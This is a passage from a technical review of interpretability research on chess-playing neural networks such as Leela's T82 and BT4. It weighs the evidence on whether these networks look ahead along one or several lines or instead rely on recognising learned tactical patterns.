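Here M is the average size of the activations in that layer and k sets the strength. The best setting, k = −0.5 at layer 13, makes T82 give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. On the standard 10,000 puzzles, it raises the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.5%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. The researchers also applied this setting to the forgotten dataset, which they had not used to choose it, and recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. Random directions had a much smaller effect on the standard set.

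The steering vector is the same for every square and every position, so the information about which move wins a particular puzzle has to come from T82 itself. This fits the view that the solution is still available at layer 13 but a preference for safety outweighs it.

But the same setting also solves 34.4% of the standard puzzles whose solution never ranked first at any layer, so in those it could not have been restoring an earlier first choice. The winning move in a puzzle is usually aggressive, so a push towards aggression would help even a network that picked its forcing moves by rule of thumb. Steering recovers 62.4% of the forgotten standard puzzles, nearly twice the rate for the others. An earlier first place evidently makes recovery more likely, though this may be partly because the network was already closer to choosing the solution in these puzzles.

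One possible explanation is that steering merely promotes captures, checks and sacrifices as types of move. Terms that distinguish these types well do tend to recover more forgotten puzzles (correlation 0.45), but three of the four safety-related terms recover clearly more than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of T82's own king, is barely above the prediction.

The best evidence for a late override comes from steering much earlier, at layer 2. This steering recovers 240 forgotten puzzles, and in those puzzles the solution's probability follows almost the same course through the intermediate layers as it does without steering. About three quarters of its gain in log odds appears only in the final layer. If steering had helped T82 find a better solution, the improvement would probably have appeared sooner. Sandmann and colleagues concede that they can't say how the network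 implements this preference for safety, and they steered only T82.

### What training would have asked for

T82 may have chosen the safe move because the search it learned to imitate would also have chosen it. To test this, the researchers ran the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle, with the original settings. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the solution, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, T82 would have learned to play the solution.

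On forgotten puzzles, the final layer moves T82 away from that target, raising the average cross-entropy loss from 1.72 for the policy read after layer 13 to 2.22 for the final output. On solved puzzles, it cuts the loss from 1.03 to 0.52. The researchers think that positions like the forgotten ones were probably absent from the training games. If so, T82 would have learned a caution that helps in ordinary chess and applied it to rare positions where it is wrong.

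The complete engine corrects most of these mistakes. It plays the solution in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it searches 8 positions, and in 97.8% when it searches 800. The search finds the solution because it plays the risky move on its internal board and evaluates the resulting position, while T82 has to evaluate the move from the original position in one pass.

### Does T82 also follow the move it plays?

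All three look-ahead tests, including the additional ones in the paper's appendix, follow the line of the correct move. In the queen puzzle, they examine what comes after the capture on f1, but none examines what T82 represents about the game after the queen retreats to c8.

A network would therefore pass the tests if it followed the mating line and also worked out what happens after the retreat, or if it followed only the mating line and then played the retreat because it looked safe. The second case would resemble the fallback strategy Jenner described, except that Jenner's network falls back when the line fails, whereas T82 would be abandoning a line that works.

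The timing in the queen puzzle gives some support to the second picture. When L12H12 acts in layer 12, the logit lens already gives the capture on f1 60% and the retreat to c8 0.06%. The retreat becomes a serious candidate only in the last two layers, which leaves little computation for tracing its consequences. Similarly, in the puzzle with the rook sacrifice on g7, the king move that T82 eventually plays stays below 1% through layer 10 and finishes at 53%. This evidence is not conclusive, because the lens shows only how a move would score if the network stopped at that layer. T82 could compute a move's continuation before that continuation affects the score.

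The choice of puzzles creates a related problem, because every solution in the dataset ranked first at some layer. T82 may represent a solution's continuation because the move ranked first at that point, and keep the information after another move overtakes it. T82 would then represent a line that its final output rejects, but only because the line's first move had once ranked first. Puzzles whose solution never ranks first at any layer could help test this. If the 3rd move's square mattered in those too, T82 would be looking ahead from moves that it never ranked first. Sandmann and colleagues ran the look-ahead tests only on forgotten and solved puzzles.

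Testing the chosen move directly is hard because most of the chosen moves are quiet, so the opponent often has several sensible replies and there may be no single follow-up to look for. Cruz's method of taking the continuation from T82 could help, but only where T82 strongly favours one reply and one follow-up. The test would then need an altered board that spoils that continuation but not the rejected solution. If, in the same puzzle, patching the follow-up's square lowered the chosen move's score and patching the solution's 3rd-move square lowered the solution's score, T82 would be looking ahead along both lines.

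The value head offers some evidence on whether T82 compares the outcomes. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives the position after the solution a higher chance of winning than the position after T82's choice. But to get these estimates, the researchers had to play each move on the board and run the network again. In the single pass on the original puzzle, the value head mostly misses the win, with an average estimate of 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the solution. In the queen puzzle, its estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8% once the queen has taken on f1. T82 can evidently encode where the next move of a line will land without representing that the line wins, or at least without using that fact in its evaluation.

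The low estimates are close to what one gets by averaging over the moves T82 might play:

V(s) ≈ Σ_a p(a) · V(s after a)

Here V is the probability of winning and p(a) is the policy's probability for move a. Across the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of that 23.0% comes from the solution, which has an average policy probability of 16.9% and wins about three quarters of the time according to the value head. A network that compared the lines and evaluated the position by the best one should give an estimate much nearer 75.6%.

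There is no sign in these puzzles that the network compares lines successfully, but they are poorly suited to testing this. If it had compared the lines correctly, it would have played the solution, and the puzzle would not be in the dataset.

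## Do different candidate moves depend on separate computations?

The studies of T82 all start from a known continuation and test whether particular squares or attention heads matter to it. Lin and colleagues instead started from the candidate moves and searched all of BT4 for the components that influence each move's probability. They found that two candidate moves depend mostly on different components, and took this as evidence of "parallel reasoning". But the design of the policy head accounts for a good part of the separation. Most of the components they describe also concern the present position or the immediate move, not what comes after it.

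### Splitting the layers into features

Each square in BT4 has 1,024 activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because the network stores many kinds of information in overlapping combinations of them. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for each part of each layer that does nearly the same job using components called features, which are easier to label.

The substitute for a feed-forward network is a transcoder. It receives the same input x from a square and learns to reproduce the same output in two steps:

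z = TopK(W_E·x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D·z + b_D

The first step computes 16,384 numbers, one per feature, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step multiplies each feature's number by a fixed vector for that feature and adds up the results. Because so few features are active at once, researchers can look at the squares where a feature is strongest and work out what they have in common. For example, one feature in layer 0 is active on squares that hold the player's own pawns.

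Attention needs a different substitute because it moves information between squares. Lin and colleagues used a method that He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, developed for language models. In BT4, it replaces a layer's 32 heads with 16,384 simpler ones, again with 30 active per square. Each simple head h writes a single number to the receiving square i:

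z_i = Σ_j A_ij · (w · x_j)

Here w gives one number for each sending square j, and the weight A_ij sets how much of that number goes to square i. The terms of the sum show which squares the information came from.

He et al. wanted simpler heads because an ordinary attention head can do several unrelated jobs, and several heads can share one job. About a quarter of the simpler heads they found were spread over more than one of the original heads. If T82 is similar, experiments on single heads such as L12H12 capture only part of how information about future moves travels.

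The features are easier to interpret than BT4's own neurons. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and neurons in the feed-forward networks 2.05. Lin and colleagues wrote explicit rules for some of the features and checked how often each rule held when its feature was active. The rule for own pawns held every time. The rule for a feature marking squares where the player's queen or rook could give mate held 64.5% of the time, so the labels for tactical features are only approximate.

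The substitutes also miss some of what BT4 computes. They account for more than 60% of the variance in each module's output, but the attention substitutes do worst in the middle layers. Those errors matter here because attention is the only way information about a future move can get from one square to another.

### From features to a pathway

To measure how much a feature matters to a move, Lin and colleagues change BT4's activations h on a square and let the rest of the network run as usual:

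h̃ = h + α · a · W

Here a is the feature's activation and W its fixed vector. With α = −1, the change removes the feature's contribution. The feature's effect on move m is the resulting change in probability:

E(f, m) = P(m after the change) − P(m before)

The intervention acts on BT4 itself rather than on a chain of substitutes, so the substitutes' errors don't build up from layer to layer. But it still misses anything the features don't capture.

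A single position can have 57,600 active features, 30 on each of 64 squares in each of 30 modules. The researchers keep the ones that most influence the chosen move, 200 in the case study and 100 in the statistics. They then remove each of these again and link it to any feature on the list that changes by more than 10% in a later layer. They call the resulting map from the input to one move a reasoning pathway.

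### A mate in one that BT4 ranks second

BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, so the main case study, the three-move position from the discussion of raw scores, is a rare failure. BT4 gives the mating move, a queen capture on h7, only 28.8%, less than a pawn capture on g7 and barely more than a queen capture on d7.

The mate works because White's bishop on d3 covers h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the probability of the mate only to 23.4%. Reversing the features, with α = −2, lowered it to 0.7%. This larger drop is harder to interpret, because reversing a feature may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play.

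Black's rook on f7 would spoil the mate if it defended h7, but a black knight on g7 blocks it. One attention feature marks the squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank, and is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7 lowered the probability of the mate to 9.3%. This fits the feature's label, but a control would make it more convincing. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* found that shifting another chess network's activations along a direction for pinned pieces changed its evaluation, but control tests, including one with a placebo direction for a broader concept, exposed problems with the obvious interpretation. The equivalent control here would be to copy an unrelated, similarly strong feature to h7.

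Removing the feature that detects White's g2 pawn raises the mate's probability to 90.6%, as the earlier table showed, even though the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn itself from the board raises the probability to 91.7%, so the feature evidently represents the pawn.

Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to the pawn's protection of the white queen on h3. Without the pawn feature, a later feature for queen exchanges weakens by 37%, and they infer that BT4 then treats the queen as unprotected and favours moving it. They conclude that the pawn feature had made BT4 favour a defensive setup too strongly, which resembles T82's late shift to safe play.

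The explanation covers only a small part of the effect. When the researchers steered the queen-exchange feature directly with α = −2, the mate's probability rose by 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 when they removed the pawn feature. The probability of queen takes d7 rose by 2.0 points, as one would expect if steering made BT4 more likely to move the queen. But removing the pawn feature lowered that move's raw score and left it with almost no probability. Something else must connect the g2 pawn to these moves.

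The same result means that the separation between pathways can only be partial. One feature in the first layer strongly affects the raw scores of all three candidate moves, raising one and lowering two. This isn't surprising, since every move depends on where the pieces stand.

### How much two pathways share

To measure the separation across many positions, the researchers compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves. If V_A and V_B are the two lists, the path overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

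O = |V_A ∩ V_B| / |V_A ∪ V_B|

If two lists of 100 features have n in common, they contain 200 − n distinct features in total, so their overlap is O = n/(200 − n), and n = 200·O/(1 + O). An overlap of 7.05% therefore means that the lists share about 13 of their 100 features.

| Comparison | Mean path overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident: top two moves at least 80 points apart | 1.63% | 3 |
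| Undecided: top two moves at most 20 points apart | 8.39% | 15 |
| Top two moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

So most of the strongest features for one move are not on the other move's list. But the two lists still share about 40 times as many features as expected by chance, and they leave out thousands of weaker features that the moves might also share.

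Some of the shared features may carry general information about the position. Leela Chess Zero's developers reported that in about half the heads of BT4's layer 12, every square attends to the same three squares, b2, b4 and a3. They suggest that these three squares may collect information about the whole board and pass it on.

Monroe and colleagues found a similar division in Maia-3, a network with a related design that imitates human players. Its attention weights combine a geometric part, which reflects how pieces move, with a part that depends on the content of the squares. Within a position, the content part is similar for every receiving square (average correlation 0.82), while the geometric part is almost uncorrelated between receiving squares (0.005). The computations for different candidate moves could therefore share information about the position but each use their own geometry.

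How much computation candidate moves share may also vary by layer. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* compared Maia-3 at different skill settings and found that one head in an early layer contributes about equally at every setting, while stronger play uses deeper heads for more specialised work. Measuring the overlap at each layer of BT4 would show whether its candidate moves also start from shared features and separate later.

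### Problems with ranking by probability

Lin and colleagues rank features by their effect on a move's probability, which makes it hard to detect features that help two competing moves. Suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 45%. Removing a feature that adds 1 to A's score alone lowers A's probability to 23%, but removing one that adds 1 to both scores lowers it only to 38%. The two features contribute equally to A's score, but the shared one has less than a third of the effect on A's probability, so it may not rank in the top 100.

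The paper doesn't specify whether a feature counts as influential for a move if removing it raises that move's probability. If such features don't count, the softmax reduces the overlap between the lists, because most features that support A lower B's probability. If they do count, the softmax increases the overlap, because the same feature would be influential for both moves, and the low overlap would be stronger evidence of separate computations. Measuring effects on raw scores instead of probabilities would remove this ambiguity, as it would in Cruz's experiment.

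The fall in overlap from 8.39% to 1.63% also may not mean that BT4 separates its moves more cleanly when the choice is clear, because the second move's list may be noisy. In confident positions, the top two moves are at least 80 percentage points apart, so the second has a probability of at most 10%. Lin and colleagues prefer moves above 25% for their detailed case studies because smaller probabilities are more susceptible to noise. A noisy list would overlap less with the first move's list.

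### Links within and between pathways

The other two measures concern how features affect one another. For an earlier feature i and a later feature j, the researchers remove i and record the relative change in j's activation:

E(i, j) = (a_j after − a_j before) / a_j before

Path cohesion is the average of this effect over pairs of features from the same pathway. Path coupling is the average over pairs with one feature from each pathway. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%. Cohesion is also higher than coupling in the other groups of positions.

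The contrast between 67.1% and 1.8% is more informative than either number alone. The 67.1% can't mean that each earlier feature supplies two thirds of each later one, since the contributions to a feature with dozens of predecessors would then add up to far more than 100%. The rule that keeps only 30 features per square active probably inflates the figure, because a feature that drops to 31st place counts as a 100% loss.

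Low coupling is consistent with BT4 scoring its candidate moves separately and combining them only in the softmax. It also agrees with Cruz's finding that L12H12 in T82 keeps two branches separate. But coupling is an average, so it could be low even if a small component compares the moves. Two lists of 100 features form 10,000 pairs. If 20 of those pairs had an effect of 100% and the rest had none, coupling would be 0.2%, even though those 20 pairs might determine the move.

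### What the policy head already separates

The policy head scores a move using only its starting and landing squares. In the case study, the pawn capture's score therefore depends on f6 and g7, while the mate's score depends on h3 and h7. After the last attention layer, nothing on h7 can change the pawn capture's raw score. Monroe and colleagues use the same kind of policy head. They chose it because it matches the way chess moves work, and they report that it makes the network easier to interpret.

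BT4's features follow this design. In 1,000 random positions, Lin and colleagues measured what fraction of the features' total effect on the top move came from the move's own two squares. The fraction rises with depth and is close to 100% in the last layer. Two moves with no square in common must therefore rely on different squares by the end of the network. Moves that start from the same square have that square in common, and they overlap the most.

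The researchers include the square in each feature's label, which adds to the separation because the same feature on h7 and on g7 has two labels. BT4 has a last-layer feature that marks the landing square of the move it ranks first, and another layer might have a feature that marks promising captures on any square. If the lists follow these labels, BT4 could evaluate two captures on different squares in the same way and the overlap would still be zero.

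The location of features on the board would also produce high cohesion and low coupling. A feed-forward network processes one square at a time, so features on the same square can affect each other directly, while features on different squares can only do so through attention. When one move's features are concentrated on h3 and h7 and another's on f6 and g7, we should expect stronger links within each group than between the groups.

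Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their results match the design of the policy head, but the random-feature baseline doesn't account for that design. A better comparison would be a chess network with the same policy head but far fewer layers, so that it could do little lookahead. If its candidate moves were just as separate, the separation in BT4 would not be evidence of anything special about how BT4 reasons.

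### Whether the pathways contain future moves

BT4's computation can fairly be called "parallel" in that it scores several moves in one pass, partly with different features. Calling it "reasoning" is harder to justify from the three measures, because none of them depends on what the features represent. A network that judged each move only by attacks and defences on the current board could have low overlap, high cohesion and low coupling.

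In the main case study, the features mostly describe the current board, mainly which squares the bishop and rook control and whether the queen is protected. The feature closest to representing a future move marks squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, but this is a general threat, not a reply to a particular candidate move. These features would be enough for BT4 to find a mate in one.

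Four further cases in the paper's appendix come closer to look-ahead:

| Move BT4 chooses | Future events on its pathway |
|---|---|
| A knight move that stops a mate on h7 | The knight's defence of h7 from its new square |
| Queen to c4, check | The opponent's threatened mate, which the move also prevents |
| Knight to g6, check | The rook's mate on h4 |
| Knight to e5 | A later queen check on f7, the development of a bishop to g2 and the reply queen to e7 |

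The knight sacrifice on g6 is the same combination as in Jenner and colleagues' running example. Rook-attack features are active on h4, where the mate will happen, and an attention feature in the last layer carries information from h4 to g6. This extends the evidence for single-line look-ahead to a second network and describes the steps in more detail, but only in one position.

The knight move to e5 is the most interesting case for whether the network looks ahead along several lines. BT4 gives it a probability of 42.7%, so more than half the probability goes to other moves. Lin and colleagues note that a player rated above 2100 might prefer the natural bishop move to g2. The same bishop move appears on the pathway for the knight move, and they interpret it as a later developing move that the knight move supports. But the bishop can also go to g2 immediately, so the features may represent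 a rival candidate instead of a continuation. A pathway for the bishop move could help distinguish these two interpretations, but the paper shows only the one for the knight move.

The other three appendix cases also follow only the move BT4 chooses, so none can show future moves on two pathways at once. The mate-in-one position has pathways for several candidates, but the features described there don't include the candidates' continuations.

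Work on features in other chess networks doesn't fill this gap. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on two of Maia-3's eight layers and labelled the first 20 features from each. Some concern a possible next move, such as moving the player's knight to a square where it would give check, and others describe pins, weak kings or contested squares. Several have no clear interpretation. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they did not test whether features for one candidate move's continuation affect that move's score.

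An earlier study did set good lines against bad ones. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, used an older, convolutional Leela network and sampled an optimal and a suboptimal line from each starting position. For a position t moves into each line, Poupart joined its activations to those of the starting position s₀:

h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(s_t⁺)] and h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(s_t⁻)]

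The method then sorts features into a common group c and a contrasting group d by adding a penalty to the training loss:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The first term grows when a common feature differs between the two lines, and the second grows when a contrasting feature is active in both. The contrasting features should therefore represent what distinguishes good play from bad.

The features only weakly distinguished optimal lines from suboptimal ones. A probe that used all of them scored 0.578 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where random guessing would score about 0.5. In criticisms that Poupart published, reviewers said the paper relied on a few hand-picked examples and did not show how the features affect the choice of move.

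Even a strong result would not have shown that the network looks ahead along both lines. Poupart obtained h(s_t⁺) and h(s_t⁻) by playing out the moves and running the network on the later boards, so a feature that appears there may describe a piece that has already arrived on its new square. Showing look-ahead along both lines would require finding that the features for both continuations are active while the network processes the starting position.

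## Could recognition of learned patterns explain the same results?

Chess players can often play a combination immediately because they recognise it, without working through the moves. Similarly, Leela's network may have learned many tactical patterns that span several moves, and a future move's square may matter only because it is part of one of these patterns. The network would then have no general procedure for working through moves.

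The pseudonymous LessWrong forum writer p.b. (2024) makes this objection most fully in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, after first raising it in a discussion with Jenner about the 2024 results.

### A pattern that includes future moves

In the knight sacrifice on g6, Black's pawn captures the knight and a white rook mates on h4. p.b. describes how a network could learn this from examples. It would first learn that the knight move is often good when the black king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Some of these sacrifices fail, so training would add exceptions for positions where a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or where a black knight on g2 guards h4. Eventually the pattern would include the squares that several pieces will have to move to.

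A network that recognizes learned patterns could produce the main results of the 2024 experiments. It would need to keep track of whether the rook can mate on h4, and h4 is a natural place to store that information. Patching h4 would then make the network less likely to choose the sacrifice, and some attention head would have to carry the information to g6. A network that works through the moves needs the same information, so p.b. argues that these methods cannot distinguish the two kinds of network, even in principle.

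Other research gives some support to the pattern-recognition explanation. Jenner and colleagues themselves cite work suggesting that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which would suit a large collection of heuristics. In Maia-3, a related chess network, Monroe and colleagues also found features for forks and pins that are most active on the squares involved in the tactic.

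BT4's tactical features may be quite specialised. Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of several features and measured how often the feature activated in cases the rule covered. For three tactical features, including one for mate threats by the enemy queen, the share was only 8% to 12%. The researchers think their rules are broader than what the features respond to. One would expect this if BT4 had many detectors for variants of the same tactic. But the method can split one kind of information across several features, so the low figures are weak evidence of specialisation.

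### Is there a boundary between patterns and look-ahead?

Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a spectrum, with a look-up table at one end and a tree search without heuristics at the other. A network could memorise the g6 sacrifice for those exact squares, apply the same mechanism to the mirror image with the king on a8, or, more generally still, learn that the h7 pawn cannot safely capture on g6, whatever piece lands there. Jenner would place Leela somewhere in the middle and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

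p.b. still considers all of these pattern recognition, because look-ahead should also work for combinations the network has never seen. Suppose no training game contained a piece that could block the rook's mate. A network relying on learned patterns might have a good mechanism for working out where bishops can go, but nothing would connect the bishop's retreat to h6 with the failure of the sacrifice. A network that follows the moves would reach the position with the rook on h4 and find the block.

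Jenner answered with another series of intermediate cases. A network that had seen a bishop block a mate on h4 might apply the lesson only to the h-file, to all rook mates, to bishop mates as well, or even to attacks that trap a queen. With each step, the network needs fewer examples and what it has learned looks more like a general procedure. Jenner sees no obvious point at which pattern recognition becomes a general procedure.

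Part of this disagreement is about what "look-ahead" means. Jenner's definition doesn't specify an algorithm, so a sufficiently detailed pattern can meet it, whereas p.b. has in mind a procedure that makes moves internally and then assesses the resulting position. The remaining factual question is how widely the same mechanism works, and the 2024 results offer some evidence on that.

The probe that finds the 3rd move's target square has only about 49,000 learned parameters, yet it works across different pieces and parts of the board. T82 must therefore encode many follow-ups in a common format, rather than using an unrelated code for each tactic. Thousands of separate detectors could still produce results in that format. Later layers have to use those results, so training could favour a common format even if no common procedure produces them.

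### A test on composed problems

p.b. used the value head to separate the two accounts. If the network finds the first move of a mating combination by following the line to mate, the value head should also give a high chance of winning. If the network picks the move by recognizing a learned pattern, the estimate could be much lower.

The test used composed problems, whose solutions are meant to be hard to guess and which differ from positions that arise in games. p.b. took 193,704 of them from the website of Schwalbe, the German problem society. Removing those with made-up rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424. In many of these, White is already winning and the challenge is to find the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems in which exactly one move wins. In 1,274 of these, White can force mate in fewer than ten moves.

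The network found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas people and search programs generally find longer mates harder. Its average estimated chance of winning was about 40% for the mates it solved, regardless of length, and about 30% for those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero even in problems the network had solved.

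The result for longer mates is the least informative of these, and p.b. gives the likely reason. The composer of a short problem has few moves to surprise the solver, so the first move is probably more surprising. The constant 40% win estimate is harder to explain away. A mate in four takes seven moves, counting both sides, which is about as far as Cruz found any sign of look-ahead in T82. If look-ahead decided many of these problems, the win estimate should have been higher for mates in two or three than for mates in six or eight, but it was not.

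Jenner replied that the problems are probably too hard. Leela may get the first move right in many of them partly by luck, because the move is natural even to a player who doesn't see why it wins. Such problems would lower the average win estimate without showing what happens when the network does understand the tactic.

A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the network sees the win in a fraction f of the solved mates and gives them a 95% chance of winning, while the rest get the same 30% as the mates it missed. The average is then 40% if

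0.95f + 0.30(1 − f) = 0.40

which gives f ≈ 0.15. On these assumptions the network registers the win in about one solved mate in seven. The true figure could be lower, since p.b. notes that solved and unsolved problems may differ in other ways, such as material.

Even then, f measures how often the network evaluates its position as winning, which is a stricter requirement than representing the next moves. In the forgotten puzzles, too, T82's average estimate of its winning chances is low, yet its score for the solution usually depends on the square where the 3rd move lands. The composed problems are therefore better evidence against a procedure that follows a line and evaluates the position at its end than against look-ahead in Jenner's sense.

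### How much the 2024 filter excludes

Jenner and colleagues used their weak-network filter partly to exclude lucky guesses, so a correct first move in the remaining puzzles was better evidence that T82 had detected the tactic. The value head also responded to the same interventions as the policy, so the information about the 3rd move affected the estimated chance of winning in those puzzles.

But the filter excludes only the patterns the weak network could learn. T82 has about 280 times as many parameters and can store far more patterns, including rarer ones with more exceptions, so the puzzles that only T82 solves may be the ones that require those additional patterns. p.b. had considered a similar filter for the composed problems but expected the opposite objection, that problems chosen because one transformer fails on them would naturally be hard for a larger one too.

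By the end of the exchange, the two were fairly close. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, since the experiments cover a narrow set of puzzles. p.b. conceded that the results also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps, and that proving Leela doesn't look ahead would take control over the training data or much better tools for examining networks. They still disagreed about whether the composed problems rule out a substantial role for deliberate calculation. Jenner thought this was too strong a conclusion to draw from one unusual set of problems. The calculation above supports Jenner, but only for a small share of those problems.

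### Unusual positions and a different network

A network that had only memorised positions should do badly on boards unlike any in its training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, using their own 270-million-parameter network rather than a Leela network. It learned to predict Stockfish's preferred move in about 528 million positions from Lichess games, and nothing forces its moves to be legal.

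Before training, the researchers removed every position with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three white queens, and every position in which a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, including positions from Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The most extreme set had up to 15 white knights and four white rooks.

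| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual material | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network clearly learned rules that apply beyond its training positions, but its ability to choose good moves carries over less well. The 2.0% partly reflects the large number of good moves on those boards, but the network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time. A random choice would do about as well if such a board has 70 legal moves.

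The puzzle results are the most relevant to look-ahead, and the network did only slightly worse on the unusual puzzles. It found the whole solution in 54.7% of them, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones. However, puzzles with unusual material may still involve familiar tactics. A third knight in a far corner doesn't change a mate on the other side of the board, so the network could still recognize the mate from a learned pattern.

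One of the network's rare errors looks very much like the result of a learned pattern that lacks an exception for pinned pieces. In an unusual puzzle, it moved the black queen to g2, which would have been checkmate. The move was illegal because the queen was pinned, shielding its own king from a white queen. The network made an illegal move in four of the 342 unusual puzzles with a pinned piece.

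Results from whole games were similar. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Stockfish searches in both variants, so it loses little without familiar openings. Against opponents on Lichess, many of whom may also depend on memorised openings, the network's rating was about the same in both variants, at 1550 and 1571. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network finished last but won 107 of 500 games.

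Mészáros and colleagues conclude that their network captures more of the structure of chess than statistical pattern matching alone would, but adapts its strategy only to a limited extent. It is uncertain how far this carries over to Leela, because the two networks differ greatly in strength (a Lichess bot that uses only a Leela policy network has reached more than 2600) and the researchers did not examine whether theirs represents future moves. Language models are even less like Leela. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that their play is decent in positions like those they probably trained on and brittle elsewhere.

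For T82, the forgotten puzzles come closest to such a test. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in training, yet the signs of look-ahead still appeared. This is some evidence that T82 represents future moves even in positions it has not memorised, although new positions can still contain patterns the network learned in training.

The same puzzles are also evidence against a reliable look-ahead procedure. In 45.6% of them the solution ends in checkmate, and about half of those, roughly 2,000 puzzles, are mates in two. A network that followed the three moves and checked for mate would have no reason to play anything else. Sandmann and colleagues attribute these failures to the late shift towards safe play. On the pattern view, the network adds up one learned pattern that favours the sacrifice and others that favour caution, and the steering experiments are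 consistent with either explanation.

### Two lines or two patterns

If the network only recognizes learned patterns, it could still recognize several at once. In the invented position from the first section, the queen sacrifice leads to a smothered mate, which players know by sight. After the queen trade, White's knight has to retreat from a pawn. A network might have one pattern for the mate and another for the threatened knight, and both could be active in the same pass. Its activations would then encode both the jump to f7 and the retreat to g4, even though it had followed neither line.

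Recognition of learned patterns can explain most of the evidence that the network looks ahead along several lines. In Cruz's puzzles with two candidate moves, disturbing the square of one move's follow-up would weaken the pattern behind that move, and the softmax would raise the other move's probability. The separate features that Lin and colleagues found for BT4's top two moves could belong to separate patterns. The links that attention head L12H12 makes between different lines in the positions with two mates also fit this explanation.

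Learned patterns may even make it easier to represent several lines. A transformer processes all 64 squares at once, so it can detect two patterns in the same few layers. Working out one line and then the next would take more layers, and T82 has only 15. But look-ahead could also follow both lines in parallel, so this is at most weak evidence for patterns.

The pattern view is therefore compatible with look-ahead along several lines, and evidence for a second line doesn't refute it. If the network represents both continuations in one pass and each affects the score of its own first move, it looks ahead along two lines in the sense used here, however it came to represent them. The pattern view is a stronger objection to the claim that the network searches. Two learned patterns can each raise the score of a move because such moves usually work, without the network determining how either line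 ends in the position on the board.

### What would tell them apart

The two accounts differ in what they predict for unfamiliar positions.

| Test | If the network relies on learned patterns | If it has a general procedure | Done on Leela? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the forced line | Length matters little if the first move looks natural | Longer lines are harder | Yes, on composed problems |
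| Remove one tactic from the training data | The network misses that tactic | The network still finds it | No |
| Join familiar tactics in a new sequence | Accuracy falls as the sequence becomes less familiar | Accuracy depends mainly on length and the number of options | No |
| Change a rule and retrain without tactics | Each tactic needs new examples | Tactics adapt together | No |

p.b. proposed a version of the second test. One would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but remove one type of mate from the examples for the second task. The network would still know the right moves. If it could follow them to the end, it should recognise the mate as well. Jenner expected the network to recognise the missing mates if they were of a very narrow type. For a broad type, such as all mates on the back rank, Jenner was much less sure, but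 thought success plausible if the two tasks shared most of their computation.

p.b. suggested testing Leela under altered rules by retraining it on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to mate one king. Jenner predicted that Leela would learn these faster than a new network, but mostly because of something closer to pattern recognition. Faster learning alone would therefore do little to show whether Leela looks ahead.

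A more specific change might work better. Suppose knights moved three squares and one instead of two and one. The experimenter would retrain T82 on quiet positions until it handled the new knights well, then test it on sacrifices that end in a knight mate. If T82 uses its knight heads to work out what a knight will attack from a future square, it should find many of these mates immediately. If it relies on memorised mates, it would first need training on examples of the new ones.

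Cruz argues that finding the same attention patterns at different stages of a line counts against mere memorisation, but admits that the experiments cannot show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. Cruz suggests testing positions absent from the training data and chess with slightly different rules. The first test may not require retraining, because Leela's training data is available under an open licence. Researchers could count how often each tactic occurs in the data and check whether patching the 3rd move's square has a smaller effect for rarer tactics.
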